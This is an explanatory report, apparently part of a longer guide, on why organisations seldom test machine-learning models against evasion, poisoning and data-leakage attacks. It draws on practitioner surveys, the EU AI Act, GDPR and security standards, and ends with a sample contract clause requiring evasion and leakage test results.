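Even the five are not all clear attacks. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In a third, job applicants flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. A fourth was described too vaguely to judge.

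The last of these is the most instructive for the hospital group. Employees of a partner company who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation, and they stalled or sabotaged the work. When Grosse and colleagues asked why poisoning might be irrelevant, the most common answer (14 replies) was that outsiders could not reach the training data, but these employees already had access because labelling was their job.

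The true rate of attacks could be higher or lower than 3.6%, because the survey measures how many people noticed an attack and could describe it. The researchers recruited some respondents from online groups, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, so these people may have been unusually alert. But hardly anybody monitors models for attacks, and a successful evasion looks like an ordinary mistake, so respondents may also have missed some attacks.

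Some attacks came up only by accident. In answer to a question about membership inference, one respondent described evasion instead, writing that users tested which comments set off a spam filter and then shared the results. One of the start-up employees, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems but no "systematic scientific approaches to crime".

Grosse and colleagues also asked about an invented attack, in which altered training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still called it highly relevant, so part of the concern reported in such surveys is probably politeness or guesswork. The 18 respondents from healthcare were no more worried about membership inference than the others, but with so few of them, the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

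### Why the work goes undone

The most basic obstacle is that nobody takes responsibility for these risks. Several of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed assigned that responsibility to the security programmer, the IT department, the web developers or the owner of the company. Many of the security staff whom Kumar and colleagues met assumed that popular ML libraries from large companies had already been tested against attacks. Organisations that rented ML from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle security. Swedish suppliers in an earlier study left such decisions to their clients, so a weakness can pass along the whole supply chain while each party believes that another has dealt with it.

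Poisoning makes the problem worse because it involves several departments. In the hospital group, the team that buys the labelling would bring in a contractor's bad labels, the modelling team would train on them, and the staff who run the service would see the wrong flags months later. Mink and colleagues found that such teams often knew little about one another's work. One data scientist simply received data from the client and trained on it. Several participants assumed that internal data was safe without knowing whether anybody had checked it.

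Time and money are the next obstacles. One participant said projects were so short that there was "no time nor energy" for defences. The only participant who worked in military intelligence thought a proper defence would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. A defence team may cost that much, but a test costs much less. If a tester charged $1,500 a day, the ten days of attacks in the hospital group's evasion requirement would cost $15,000, plus computing.

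Managers tend to approve funding after an incident, and teams without monitoring rarely detect one. A start-up employee whose product accepts images from the public told Bieringer and colleagues that poisoning was not a concern because the company had not observed much of it. If the company never looks for poisoning, it will not notice any until the damage is obvious.

Some teams also refuse to give up accuracy for security. A financial forecasting analyst told Mink and colleagues that a bank would not accept losses from a less accurate model, so the security staff would have to adapt. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project. Both positions are reasonable, but a team can choose between them only if it knows how likely an attack is and how much accuracy the defence takes away, and almost none of the teams had measured either.

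The last obstacle is tools. None of the 21 interviewees knew of a ready-made defence, and several said they would look for one in a Python package or their cloud provider's menus. Free toolkits for testing models existed (Kumar and colleagues listed three in 2020), but they had not reached the interviewees. Boenisch and colleagues cite research on ordinary software suggesting that good tools help too little when developers have to turn on the secure option themselves. An evasion test that runs whenever a team builds a new version of its model would therefore probably help more than another toolkit.

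### What goes with taking action

Ordinary software security had the same problem until a serious enough incident occurred. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server because of an error in one line of code. The following January, Microsoft stopped all new development for two months and had its programmers work with security experts to fix the known bugs. Its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps for every stage of a project, grew out of that work. Kumar and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, report that reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database. Other things also changed between those versions, but more than 100 organisations have since adopted some form of the method.

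For ML, the evidence is only statistical. Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven general measures, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, each respondent's organisation had. Organisations tended to have more of them if someone had already got around their AI (p = 0.012), if the respondent expected an attack in the next year (p = 0.013), or if the organisation had more experience with ML (p = 0.004). Here p is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if no real link existed. Company size made no significant difference.

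Incidents may make teams act, or the link may run the other way, because an organisation with incident response and good records is more likely to notice that somebody has fooled its model. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The seven measures are also general, so a high count does not mean that anybody had tested a model against evasion or leakage.

Training in security may matter as well. Kakkad and colleagues asked 12 professionals about their backgrounds and how concerned they were about attacks on ML. Concern was associated with education in security (p = 0.017) and work experience in it (p = 0.035), but not significantly with education or work experience in ML (p = 0.101 and 0.056). For privacy, one association was clear (p = 0.001) and the other borderline (p = 0.06), but the paper's text and table seem to disagree about which is for education and which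 is for work experience.

Twelve participants are too few to show much. Ten of them had worked with ML, so the test of that background compares ten people with two. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, a p-value of 0.035 counts as a link and 0.056 does not, but one different answer could reverse that. Six tests at this cut-off could also produce at least one false link as often as one time in four. Under a stricter cut-off that allows for this (0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008), only the strong privacy result still counts as a link. The researchers recruited participants at a cybersecurity conference for women and among one university's alumni, and people who choose to study security may already have been worried about attacks. Still, the result agrees with the larger survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which people who knew about attacks on ML rated them as more relevant.

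Customers can also make a team act. Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had taken security courses only because a client or an agency required a certificate, and such courses got priority. But none of the interviewees had taken one that covered attacks on models, and the researchers knew of no certificate that covers them. Employers' general training also left out these attacks and dealt with subjects such as passwords, phishing, and access to code and data.

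Some newer evidence concerns buyers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry. Customers had become more interested in security, yet one company had not changed its model or security systems. Another participant could not assure clients that an AI system was secure because the company could not get that assurance from its supplier.

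### What the law asks for

Legal duties seem to change what teams consider important. In their 2026 interviews, Wang and colleagues found that practitioners treat the law almost as a specification. Rules against harmful content lead them to prioritize robustness, audits lead them to prioritize explainability, and anti-discrimination and data-protection laws do the same for fairness and privacy, respectively. The 50 people in their follow-up survey agreed, with an average rating of 4.24 out of 5. But the survey put all four links into one statement, so the average does not show how many people had privacy in mind, or whether they had run any tests.

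Practitioners do not always know what the law says. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no general ban on AI producing illegal or harmful content, such as instructions for making a bomb, although Wang and colleagues report that it explicitly forbids this. The Act's main security duty is in Article 15, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. If the hospital group sold its scan model in the EU, the Act would probably class it as high-risk, because software that helps doctors to diagnose usually needs outside approval as a medical device.

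Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must withstand outsiders' attempts to change how it behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its maker must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These threats are close to those on the hospital group's list. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the maker tested the system.

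Neither article sets a minimum score. A maker could argue that 80% robust accuracy is appropriate, or that 40% is, but would have to justify either figure based on the risk.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Many older summaries still give the original dates, so the current consolidated text is a more reliable source for a team's deadline.

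Data-protection law is older and covers more systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk, which includes regularly testing whether their measures work. Whether Article 32 applies to a trained model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, the Board said, a developer has to show that the chance of getting personal data out of it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The attacks the Board suggests testing for include membership inference and the reconstruction of training data.

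A regulator could ask for evidence like the hospital group's leakage test. The test would not settle whether the model is anonymous, because nobody has said which true-positive rate is "insignificant". A limit of 0.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is still five times what guessing would achieve. If the model is not anonymous, the group needs a legal basis for keeping and selling it, and a patient's request for deletion may cover the model's weights.

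In 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, published a voluntary baseline of security requirements for AI, with 13 principles that cover a system from design to retirement. The baseline addresses two of the obstacles. It assigns duties to named roles, such as the developer, the operator and whoever looks after the data, so that a task has an owner. It also requires security training to cover AI, which the courses described to Mink and colleagues did not. Developers must test a system's security before releasing it, but again there is no numerical threshold to meet.

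### Tests or paperwork?

The GDPR had made little difference to how respondents built their models when Boenisch and colleagues surveyed them more than two years after it took effect, and respondents were unsure how to apply it. Three years later, Mink and colleagues found that their interviewees did almost no testing against attacks, although many worked with clients' or customers' data. Practitioners had evidently learned to protect databases, but they thought much less about what data a model might leak. Regulators gave them little guidance on such leaks until the end of 2024.

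Financial companies offer a better precedent. Fraud detection staff told Wang and colleagues that they must be able to explain why a system flagged a transaction, because auditors ask. This duty has an effect because auditors ask about specific decisions, and a company that can't answer is in trouble. A duty to be "appropriately" robust is easier to satisfy with a document. A company can describe its access controls and say it considered adversarial examples without ever testing its own model with attacks.

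The amount of testing the new rules produce will therefore depend mainly on the details that standards and regulators add. CEN's draft standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, prEN 18282, could supply some of these details for Article 15. One of the 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* complained that current ISO standards are insufficient for evaluating AI systems because they do not assess anything in a mathematically proven way. Such proof is impractical for a large scan model, but a standard could still require a named attack, a stated limit, a minimum effort and an expiry date, all of which an inspector could check.

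Buyers don't have to wait for that. A clinic could put the following into its contract with the hospital group:

*Before each new version of the scan model goes into service, the group shall give the clinic the latest evasion and leakage results for that version. Each result shall state what the attacker knew, how much the attacker could change or ask, who ran the test, and when the result expires. If the group has no valid result, the clinic may suspend payment.*

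A clinic with ten employees could not repeat these tests or judge their quality, but its office manager could see if a result was missing or had expired.
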